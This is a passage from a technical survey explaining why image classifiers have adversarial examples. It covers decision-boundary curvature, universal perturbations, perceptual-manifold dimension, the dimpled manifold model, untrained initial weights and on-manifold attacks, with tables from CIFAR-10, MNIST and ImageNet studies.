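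Tramèr and colleagues used this result to construct as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible, all tilted towards the input gradient. On MNIST, an average of 44 perturbations with an L2 norm of 5 fooled a fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second one. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. When both networks were convolutional, an average of 15 perturbations fooled the first and 2 also fooled the second.

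Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a flaw in these counts. Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range after constructing the perturbations, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST pictures, no pair of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. The counts of 44 and 25 are therefore unreliable as dimensions, though the rates at which the perturbations fooled the networks don't depend on the angles. Even a correct count would reveal little about the boundary's shape, because a single flat boundary can produce dozens of tilted directions.

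Paiton and colleagues ran a greedy search that avoids both problems. It first looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest one at right angles to both, and so on. Every perturbed picture has to stay within the valid pixel range, so no pixel values need clipping afterwards.

The first perturbation points straight at the nearest boundary, and every later one must be perpendicular to it. If that boundary were flat, the later perturbations would run parallel to it. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around a picture, one for each rival class, so apart from effects of the pixel limits, the search would find at most nine perturbations. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures and then stopped looking, so the boundaries around these pictures must bend.

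The next table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one after a perturbation of a given L2 norm along the first and the tenth direction. Each figure is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 pictures that kept their label.

| L2 norm | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
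| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

An L2 norm of 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 picture is equivalent to changing each pixel value by about one grey level out of 255. At that length, the first direction changed the ordinary network's label for 98 of the 100 pictures, and the tenth changed it for 89. The distance needed to change the label kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly, and the perturbations remained hard to see. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations became noticeable at around the twentieth direction. All these distances are upper bounds.

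The boundary could be close along each of the 50 perturbation directions but far away between them. To check this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the perturbations and searched for the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary mostly varied smoothly from one perturbation direction to the next, although in a few cross-sections the boundary was much farther away between them. They concluded that the boundary stays close throughout a large continuous subspace.

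That conclusion covers only some of the directions they sampled, because they reported a distance only where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, this was as few as 40% of the directions. The evidence is even weaker on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the test digits. Even in a six-dimensional subspace, the ordinary network's boundary lay outside the valid range in 90% of the sampled directions. Most MNIST pixels are already pure black or white, which leaves little room to change them in many directions at once.

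### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

A boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions can bend by a different amount in each direction. Let F be the lead of one class's logit over another's, so that the boundary between the two classes is the set of points where F = 0. At a boundary point z, the curvature in a direction v along the boundary is

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

where ∇F is the gradient of F at z and H is the table of its second derivatives. A curvature of zero means the boundary is flat in that direction. Otherwise, its size is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend.

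Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed the curvature of two CIFAR-10 networks' decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 pictures. The boundaries were almost flat in the large majority of directions. In the few directions where they curved noticeably, the curvature was more often negative than positive. An adversarial copy of a picture lies just across the same stretch of boundary, so the curvature measured from its side has the opposite sign. The researchers used this difference in sign to tell slightly perturbed pictures from originals.

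Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, however, called the boundaries of their ship-and-plane network far from linear. They drew straight lines between pairs of boundary points and found that the two classes' probabilities rarely stayed equal along them. The two findings are compatible because curvature describes the boundary immediately around one point, while these lines joined points that could be far apart. Over such a distance, a boundary that bends in only a few directions can still move far from a flat surface.

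Paiton and colleagues think that earlier curvature formulas, including some by the same group, were inexact. The 2017 paper gives a matrix meant to project onto the boundary, but it does so only when the gradient has length 1. With a corrected formula, and with networks whose units bend smoothly where a ReLU has a kink, they found that curvature near ordinary pictures tends to be negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bows away from the picture. The boundary curved more in the first ten directions from the greedy search than in random directions, and more at points between a picture and its adversarial copy than at points between two test pictures.

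Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the pictures, as the table shows, and made it flatter. It also changed which classes lie nearby. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the wrong labels around a picture tended to come from a few classes. After adversarial training, they were spread more evenly for eight of the ten classes, all but birds and ships. In a larger network, a WideResNet, the spread increased for only six of the ten. Paiton and colleagues suggest that after adversarial training, classes that are close in input space are less likely to be similar in meaning.

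Adversarial training had a much larger effect than the choice between the two architectures. In some networks, a simpler boundary goes with higher clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures classified correctly. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimated how much boundary a network has by sampling points and using FGSM to check which of them lie within a small distance of it. Among convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout, the more accurate ones had less boundary, but in fully connected networks the relationship varied with the dataset. This relationship can't fully explain robustness, since the ordinary network in the table above had higher clean accuracy but a much nearer boundary.

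### Directions that different pictures share

If the boundary near each picture bent in its own way, an attacker would have to compute a new perturbation every time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that change the labels of most pictures. The perturbation v starts at zero, and the algorithm goes through a set of pictures:

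1. Add v to the picture and check whether the label has changed.
2. If it hasn't, find the smallest extra perturbation that takes the picture to the boundary, and add that to v.
3. If v has become larger than the limit, move it to the nearest perturbation within the limit.

The algorithm repeats this until adding v changes the network's label for a chosen share of the set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and then added the result to 50,000 others. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 255. They computed a separate perturbation for each of six networks, and it changed that network's label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the new pictures. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 pictures changed over 30% of the labels, even though those pictures included no examples of many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

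The perturbations also worked across architectures to some extent. The one made for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the pictures. The lowest fooling rate was 39.2%, for a perturbation made for GoogLeNet and tested on VGG-16. A universal perturbation works because a single direction leads across the boundaries near many pictures. Each network has several such directions. Running the algorithm on the same pictures in a different order gave perturbations nearly perpendicular to the first.

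Fawzi and colleagues connected these shared directions to curvature. They took the most curved directions near 100 training pictures and extracted the 200 directions that best summarised them. The boundary near new pictures was also strongly curved along the leading directions in this set. The 200 directions make up 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions, so a random perturbation should have about a quarter of its length in the space they span, and measurements confirmed this. Adversarial perturbations for the two networks had 64% and 60% of their length there, compared with about 10% for the difference between two random pictures. Noise within the space also changed the network's labels far more often than noise of the same size at right angles to it.

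Training a network on such perturbations helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network for five more passes over the data with ten universal perturbations mixed in, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation changed 76.2% of the network's labels, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

### Connected regions and the pocket conjecture

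Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether two points with the same label belong to the same connected piece of a decision region. They looked for a path between the points on which the label never changes. Their algorithm starts with a straight line. If the label changes along it, the algorithm splits the line at its midpoint and repeats the procedure on both halves. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm first moves it to the nearest point with the right one.

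They ran this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, for 1,000 pairs of points of each of these kinds:

- two unaltered pictures that the network gives the same label
- an unaltered picture and a picture of something else, perturbed to get the same label
- an unaltered picture and random static, perturbed to get the same label

The algorithm found a path for every pair. A picture that the network mislabels as "puma" is therefore in the same region as pictures of real pumas, and gradual changes can turn one into the other without changing the label.

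Decision regions are connected but not convex. A blend of two pictures with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually lost it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a similar pattern in their small network, where 89% of straight lines between correctly classified ships stayed within the "ship" region and every pair was connected by some path.

These experiments contradict the pocket conjecture's claim that adversarial examples are isolated, at least for the examples that attacks find. They can't rule out pockets altogether, because Fawzi and colleagues checked each path only at sampled points and could have missed a very thin strip with another label. The test also leaves out any pocket that no attack reaches.

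The conjecture's other claims are better supported. An ordinary network has adversarial examples close to nearly every test picture, and random sampling almost never finds them. This rarity is compatible with the large subspaces that Paiton and colleagues describe, because a region can extend in many directions and still take up a negligible share of the space around a picture. Fifty dimensions give an attacker many directions to choose from, but a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture has only about an eighth of its length in any given 50 of the 3,072 dimensions.

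### Why a distant class has a region close by

Real pictures occupy a tiny part of the input space, and nearly all the points that a classifier labels look like static. Most of the "ostrich" region therefore contains no ostriches, and part of it can lie close to a cat picture that is far from every real ostrich. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a hint of this when universal perturbations changed the labels of most pictures to a few dominant ones. They suggested that these labels occupy especially large regions.

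Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, explored regions far from real pictures. They used either gradient ascent or an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise a class's score. For networks trained on ImageNet or MNIST, they produced pictures that people can't recognise but that a network classifies with 99.99% confidence, such as static labelled "lion". They called these fooling images, which, unlike adversarial examples, need not be near any real picture.

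Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used the same idea to explain adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀}

Here D is the number of values in a picture, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and p₀ is usually 0.9. The set contains every possible picture, natural or not, that the network confidently assigns to class c. The sampling procedure starts from static in which every value is random between 0 and 1. It then takes small steps that raise the probability of c, clips values to that range, and stops as soon as the probability passes p₀.

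They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the samples along perpendicular axes. If the samples vary equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. They also used a second estimate that compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With a limited number of samples, this gives only a lower bound for sets of high dimension.

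| Network | Values per picture | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, natural pictures | Neighbour estimate, network's class | Neighbour estimate, natural pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not given | not given |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

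CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues counted a picture as belonging to a caption if CLIP's similarity score for the two exceeded 0.6. Natural pictures score about 0.3 with a short caption that describes them, and static scores about 0.25. As a control, the researchers used the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". It gave about the same dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise, so these dimensions don't depend on the caption having a meaning.

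Their explanation for adversarial examples is that a set that spreads in nearly all directions comes close to nearly every point. They illustrated this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the distances from its centre to its surface along its main directions. The first term comes from the dimensions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend. Each of them contributes 1/6 on average, the expected squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1. The second term is what remains if the ellipsoid isn't large enough to reach the picture in the other dimensions.

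With D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for one that extends in all D dimensions. The formula agrees with the first figure, giving 512 as d approaches zero. For the full-dimensional case, they drew the semi-axes evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3 and the formula gives about 11. The reported 50 matches their simulation, not the formula, which treats the ellipsoid as a ball and so exaggerates its reach along the short axes.

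Both values are large compared with those for adversarial examples. A common budget for CIFAR-10 lets each colour value change by 8/255, so the squared L2 norm of the change is at most about 3. The ellipsoid shows why a set gets closer to everything as its dimension rises, but the distances it gives are much larger than those to real adversarial examples.

### Robustness across 18 networks

If the explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest available attacks within a budget. The measured figure is an upper bound because a better attack may exist. As robust accuracy rose from 0% to about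 71% across the networks, the participation ratio, averaged over the classes, fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from random static to the manifold rose from almost zero to about 600.

Samples from the more robust networks also looked more like real objects. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples of the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, looked recognisably like horses, dogs and deer. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and the samples still looked like noise. The researchers found the same trend among ImageNet networks.

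A perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, however robust the network, because, like a decision region, it contains a small ball around each of its points. The set of pictures that people would call cats also has 3,072 dimensions, because a cat picture with a little grain added, in any pattern, is still a cat picture. The 10 to 20 dimensions in the table describe collections of natural photographs. The participation ratio measures how evenly samples spread, and people and networks might still differ on that measure, since light grain adds little variance, but nobody sampled the set of pictures that people recognise.

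The sampling method also affects the result. It starts from static, which already spreads evenly in all directions, and stops at the first point where the network is confident. With a million samples, the number Salvatore and colleagues used, unaltered static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for ImageNet. The ratios for the two standard networks are almost the same as those for static, so they mainly reflect the starting points and how little the samples moved. Such a sample contains very few points from the parts of the region near real photographs.

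It is still true that a small change to almost any image of static can make a standard network confident in any chosen class. Salvatore and colleagues also started from natural pictures of other classes, and found that the distances to the target class were slightly shorter and closely followed those from static. This supports the idea that each class's region passes close to nearly every input, whatever the region's dimension.

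At a threshold of 90%, no picture can belong to two classes at once, so the ten manifolds can't each fill most of the space. But a set can be close to every point without being large. Every point on a fine chessboard is near a black square, for example, even though the black squares cover only half the board.

The correlation between distance and participation ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because both are measured on the same samples and the method itself produces some of the correlation. Samples that stop close to their starting static must keep nearly all of its spread, so only samples that move far from it can have a low ratio.

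The link with robust accuracy is more informative, but it has other possible causes. Most of the robust networks went through some form of adversarial training, which could have separately raised their robust accuracy and narrowed their perceptual manifolds. The fixed 90% confidence threshold may also contribute. Robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence on the test pictures they classify correctly, while standard ones often have 95% or more. For a robust network, the search therefore has to go past the confidence of most real pictures, and may end in a more unusual part of the region. Sampling each network at its own typical confidence would show how much of the correlation comes from this. To establish cause, researchers would have to narrow the manifolds directly, without training on adversarial examples, and see whether robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks was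 trained specifically to reduce the dimension.

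## What the training data leave undetermined

Natural pictures fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the input space, called the data manifold. The training loss depends only on a network's answers at the training pictures, which all lie on or near this manifold. Training can therefore leave the answers just beside the manifold largely undetermined, even when every answer on it is correct. This may be one reason perceptual manifolds spread so far beyond natural pictures.

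### A weight that the data never constrain

In a simple example, inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 at every training and test point. Points of class A have x₁ of 1 or more, and points of class B have x₁ of −1 or less. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts A if the score is positive. The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is the rate at which the loss changes with the score, multiplied by x₂. This is zero at every training point, so w₂ keeps its initial value.

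The distance from the point (1, 0) to the decision boundary is

w₁ / √(w₁² + w₂²)

If w₁ is 1, the distance to the boundary is 0.995 when w₂ is 0.1 and 0.0995 when w₂ is 10. Both classifiers label every point on the axis correctly, so testing on natural data cannot distinguish them. When w₂ is 10, the nearest boundary point is (0.99, −0.10), almost straight below the original point, while the nearest real example of class B is 2 away.

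### Tilted boundaries

In real data, few directions are completely flat, but many have very little variance. Tanay and Griffin calculated how far a boundary can tilt along such a direction before anyone would notice. Suppose the data are normally distributed, and let ρ be their standard deviation in the flat direction divided by that in the main direction. Let θ be the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the main direction. Tilting the vector from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of a share

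(1/π) [arctan(ρ tan θ₂) − arctan(ρ tan θ₁)]

of the data. With ρ = 0.001, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, yet a point on the main axis ends up more than six times closer to the boundary.

Tilt can be measured against the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each picture the label of the class whose average picture is closer. The deviation angle is the angle between this classifier's weight vector and that of the classifier being studied. A linear support vector machine had no adversarial examples on the pictures with a black or white right half. In a further experiment, 5% of those pictures were replaced with pure static. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the machine misclassified some training pictures and deviated by about 3°. Without the penalty, it fitted every training picture, including the static, and deviated by about 87°. Although it was still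 linear, it could now be fooled by barely visible, noise-like changes much like those that fool GoogLeNet.

On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty in seven steps raised the deviation from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With a weaker penalty than that, the classifier overfitted, matching accidents of its training set by putting weight on directions in which the digits barely vary. It never tilted along directions in which the digits don't vary at all, since these can't help it fit the training data. In the two-coordinate example, by contrast, a large vertical weight had to be there from the start.

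Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have adversarial examples because of a nonlinear version of this overfitting, and that the right penalty might remove them. But they found that the penalty on squared weights works only if the classifier operates directly on pixel values. When they rescaled the data before training so that every direction had equal variance, changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool the best classifier, even though its test error on clean digits was 1.5%.

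Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) raised this limitation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* and proposed an explanation of how a curved boundary ends up close to the data.

### The dimpled manifold model

In the dimpled manifold model, the data manifold is like a flat sheet of paper floating in a room, with red and blue points scattered over it. The decision boundary is a second sheet that lies almost flat against the paper, bulging slightly below the red points and above the blue ones. It does not separate the colours with vertical walls, as one might expect.

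Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces this shape in two phases. Before training, the boundary may pass well above part of the sheet of paper, so that all the points there get the same label and those of one colour are misclassified. Each training step pulls the boundary down at the misclassified points and barely moves it at the others, so it soon lies close to the paper. In the slower second phase, the boundary forms shallow dimples that put each point on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, and they are easier to learn than deep ones.

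In the dimpled manifold model, an adversarial perturbation can be tiny because the decision boundary it crosses is close to the natural images. It looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the surface on which natural images lie, including those of the target class. The model does not explain why perturbations transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues list as the main open problem.

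Both phases were directly visible in small networks trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the only available measurement was the average distance from test pictures to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few passes over the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, although the distance was already small before training began.

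The model also predicts that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. To test this, the researchers approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into k numbers and reconstructs it from them. Varying each of those numbers slightly gives k directions along the manifold. The researchers split each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part off it, and also ran PGD attacks confined to either the on-manifold or the off-manifold directions.

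If the gradient pointed in a random direction in n dimensions, a perturbation along it would be about √(n/k) times as long as its component along the k-dimensional manifold. If the decision boundary were also flat, an attack confined to the manifold would have to move the input about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted attack to cross it. The next table compares this baseline with the measurements.

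| Pictures | k and n | Baseline √(n/k) | Length of perturbation relative to its on-manifold part | Distance of on-manifold attack relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 and 784 | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 and 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 and 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Attacks confined to off-manifold directions had to move the input only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted ones, so nearly all of the adversarial effect comes from directions off the approximate manifold. But only the CIFAR-10 network's perturbations avoided the manifold more than chance would predict. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the MNIST perturbations fell short of that level because a linear classifier can already separate the digits. The on-manifold parts of the perturbations produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the scores on the three datasets, while the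 manifolds make up 2%, 4% and 2% of the dimensions. These numbers fit the explanation that most directions are off the manifold and training does little to flatten the score along them. They give little support to the more complicated claim that training makes the score especially steep in those directions.

The approximate manifolds are also crude. The average CIFAR-10 picture was 7.88 away from its reconstruction, but an unrestricted attack had to move it only about 0.3 to cross the decision boundary. The measured directions therefore belong to a surface that is much farther from the picture than the boundary is. They still have some visual meaning: the on-manifold part of a perturbation that turned an 8 into a 2 darkened strokes to open the 8's loops, and the on-manifold part of one that turned a plane into a ship coloured the grass blue.

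### Weights that keep their initial values

For a flat manifold, the argument from the two-coordinate example can be made exact. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks of the form

N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ·x)

whose sign gives the label. Each wᵢ is now a list of d weights, one per input value. Their assumptions are:

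- All the data lie in a flat subspace P through the origin, which leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused.
- The entries of each wᵢ start as random normal numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice.
- Each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed.
- Gradient descent trains the wᵢ on the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy.

The theorem holds because wᵢ affects the output only through wᵢ·x, so a gradient step on a training picture x changes wᵢ by a multiple of x. Every training picture lies in P, so every change to wᵢ lies in P too. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P therefore never changes, however long training lasts and whatever the labels are. This part has no effect on the output for pictures in P, but it does affect the output once a perturbation moves a picture out of P.

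At any point of P, let k be the number of hidden units that are active there. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the input gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If 784-pixel pictures lie in a 32-dimensional subspace and half the units are active, the bound is about 0.49. If the slope stays the same, a step of length 2 off the subspace therefore changes the output by about 1.

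A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label changes further along, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that a label-changing perturbation exists. They added up the untrained parts of the weights, with signs chosen to raise the units that push the output toward the other label. This direction is the same for every picture in P, apart from its sign, which depends on the picture's label. This may explain the universal perturbations found in real networks. The perturbation's length need be at most a constant times N(x) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where N(x) is the size of the output and k′ is the number of active units that push toward the other label. Training practically stops once the smallest output on a training picture reaches about (log d)². When d is large, the perturbation for pictures with that smallest output is therefore much shorter than the picture itself.

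This second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). That allows at most three hidden units for inputs of 784 pixels and about 200 for inputs of 150,528 values. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem on the gradient has no such condition.

If leftover initial weights cause the problem, starting with smaller ones should help. Lowering their standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the off-subspace gradient to 1/√d, or about 0.036 for 784 pixels. L2 regularisation, which penalises squared weights, also works in this setting. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the untrained parts of the weights by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.001, less than 1% of their original size remains after 5,000 steps.

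Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on two datasets, one of random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and one of MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. As they shrank the first layer's starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks off the subspace containing the data had to move an input farther to reach the decision boundary. The distance for attacks within the subspace barely changed.

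Real images don't lie exactly in a small flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, the 98 directions of greatest variance account for 90% of the variance, and the top 216 account for 95%. Some variance remains in the other directions, so training does change the weights along them, but slowly. A curved manifold can also extend into every dimension of the input space, in which case training would change all the weights. Melamed and colleagues pose the curved case as an open problem. Li and colleagues found no clear relationship between weight decay and accuracy under FGSM on MNIST, which also suggests that leftover weights are only part of the explanation.

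The training data also matter. Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Discussion and Author Responses*, an exchange on the website Distill, that no single ingredient of standard training can fully account for adversarial examples. They cite a specially altered dataset as a counterexample to any claim that such an ingredient causes the weakness on every dataset.

### What gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent can also produce a network that is fragile in directions the data do constrain. According to Melamed and colleagues, Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022 that this happens when the training pictures are nearly perpendicular to one another. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained for unlimited time by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow tends towards networks that maximise the margin, which is the smallest lead of the correct label on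 any training picture, relative to the size of the weights. In every network it can converge to, a small perturbation changes the label of each training picture.

A linear classifier can have the largest possible margin and still not be robust to small changes. If n training pictures x₁, …, xₙ are perpendicular to one another, each of length √d, with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, the linear classifier with the largest margin has the weight vector (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/d. It gives every training picture a score of 1 or −1, and its boundary is √(d/n) away from each. With d = 784 and n = 100, this distance is 2.8, although the pictures lie about 40 apart. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary moves a picture slightly towards every picture of the other class.

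A ReLU network with one unit per training picture could be more robust. Each unit stays at zero until the input x satisfies xᵢ·x/d > ½, and above that threshold it pushes the output toward yᵢ. No perturbation shorter than √d/2, which is 14 here, could then change a training picture's label. This network fits the training data, but the 2022 theorem implies that, under its assumptions, gradient flow does not find such robust solutions.

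Leftover initial weights can't cause this weakness, so smaller starting weights would not remove it. Weights perpendicular to all the training pictures add to a network's size without increasing its margin on any of them, so a network with the largest possible margin has none. The theorem holds only under strict limits on the number of training pictures and their overlap, and it covers perturbations only of those pictures. The 2023 result has neither restriction but requires unused dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) criticises related work by Frei and colleagues, arguing that its attacks are about as strong as the signal that separates the classes and so amount to attacks along the manifold. The paper still predicts that networks without redundant dimensions will resist imperceptible changes.

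### A separate formula in each linear region

A ReLU network's input space is divided into pieces called linear regions. The formula for the logits changes from one region to the next because different units are on, meaning they pass their input through instead of outputting zero. Linear regions differ from decision regions, since a decision region can contain many linear regions and a decision boundary can cut through a linear region.

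A network with a single input value x and two hidden units shows how little one region may reveal about the next. Let its score be

max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

and let the label be A when the score is positive. Between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and the score is x. Beyond 1, both units are on and the score is 2 − x. Someone who tested only inputs between 0 and 1 would see the score rise steadily and might expect a score of 3 at x = 3, but the actual score there is −1. The second unit's weight of −2 could have any other value without changing a single result between 0 and 1.

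The formulas are still not independent, because the first unit's weight appears in both. If training raises that weight from 1 to 1.5 to increase the score at x = 0.5, the formula beyond x = 1 becomes 2 − 0.5x. The score at x = 3 then rises from −1 to 0.5, which changes the label there.

A network with n units could have up to 2ⁿ linear regions, but real networks have far fewer. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that the average number along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units. The paper also gives an algorithm that bounds the number of regions in a ball of a given radius around a particular input. It works through the layers and finds the units that might switch on or off somewhere inside the ball. If there are C such units, the ball contains at most 2^C regions.

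One study counted the linear regions of small networks that told the digits 0 and 4 apart in MNIST pictures shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels. It counted the regions inside balls of radius 0.4 around 1,000 training pictures, 1,000 test pictures and two sets of 1,000 random pictures. Balls around training pictures tended to contain more linear regions than balls around arbitrary points. During training, however, the borders between regions tended to move away from the training pictures, and more and more of the balls around them contained only one region.

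These results are upper bounds for very small networks, and they may partly reflect the choice of random pictures. Larger pixel values tend to put units farther from the point where they switch, which lowers the count for a ball of fixed size. The results also concern the number of formulas, but many small changes in slope can matter less than one large change. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements along the line from each picture to its FGSM example are more direct evidence that the formula at a picture often stops applying before an attack ends.

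### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Unused dimensions can't explain adversarial examples that are natural-looking pictures on the data manifold. Such examples exist, but researchers disagree about how much they matter. In 2019, Stutz and colleagues used a generative model to approximate the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports that most of the ordinary adversarial examples in that study lay off the manifold, and that networks that were more robust along the manifold seemed to generalise better. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues regarded on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors.

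If that is right, the two types of example have different remedies. More training pictures would fill gaps along the manifold and should reduce the errors there, but no number of them would do much about errors in directions in which natural pictures don't vary.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated the manifold in two ways and found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. It concludes that the off-manifold explanation may be incomplete. This result may be compatible with that of Shamir and colleagues, whose on-manifold attacks had to move inputs several times farther, because success rate doesn't measure distance and an attack along the manifold may succeed often by making larger changes. The two papers also approximated the manifold differently.

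Another challenge to the off-manifold account is that these perturbations may not be meaningless artefacts. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) cites evidence from Ilyas and colleagues that networks can learn useful patterns, called non-robust features, from adversarial perturbations. If a perturbation contains patterns that also predict labels on natural pictures, training did constrain the network's response to it. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. This is possible only if natural pictures vary at least a little in those directions, because a direction with no variance can't help predict labels.

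Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural photographs, so any division into on-manifold and off-manifold examples depends on how the manifold is approximated. *When adversarial examples are excusable* therefore proposes a family of artificial datasets called Squiggles. Because the researchers control how each picture is generated, they can tell whether an altered picture is still on the manifold and recompute its true label. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) instead builds an explicit mathematical model of the manifold from the data, without an autoencoder, and uses it to create on-manifold adversarial examples whose changes people can describe in words.

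The balance between on-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples also depends on training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the image manifold, and closer still when training used a stronger attack. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. Shamir and colleagues expect a similar shift because, in their model, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, which increases the off-manifold distance to the boundary but hardly changes the on-manifold distance. On either account, as training makes a network more robust to off-manifold changes, more of the remaining adversarial examples should resemble the class the network mistakes them for.

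## The features a network relies on, and how they interfere

Weights left over from before training can make a network fragile in directions along which natural pictures hardly vary. Other explanations concern what the network has learned. It may have learned brittle patterns that do predict the label, it may store so many features in one layer that they overlap, or it may use only a small part of the differences between two classes.

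### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

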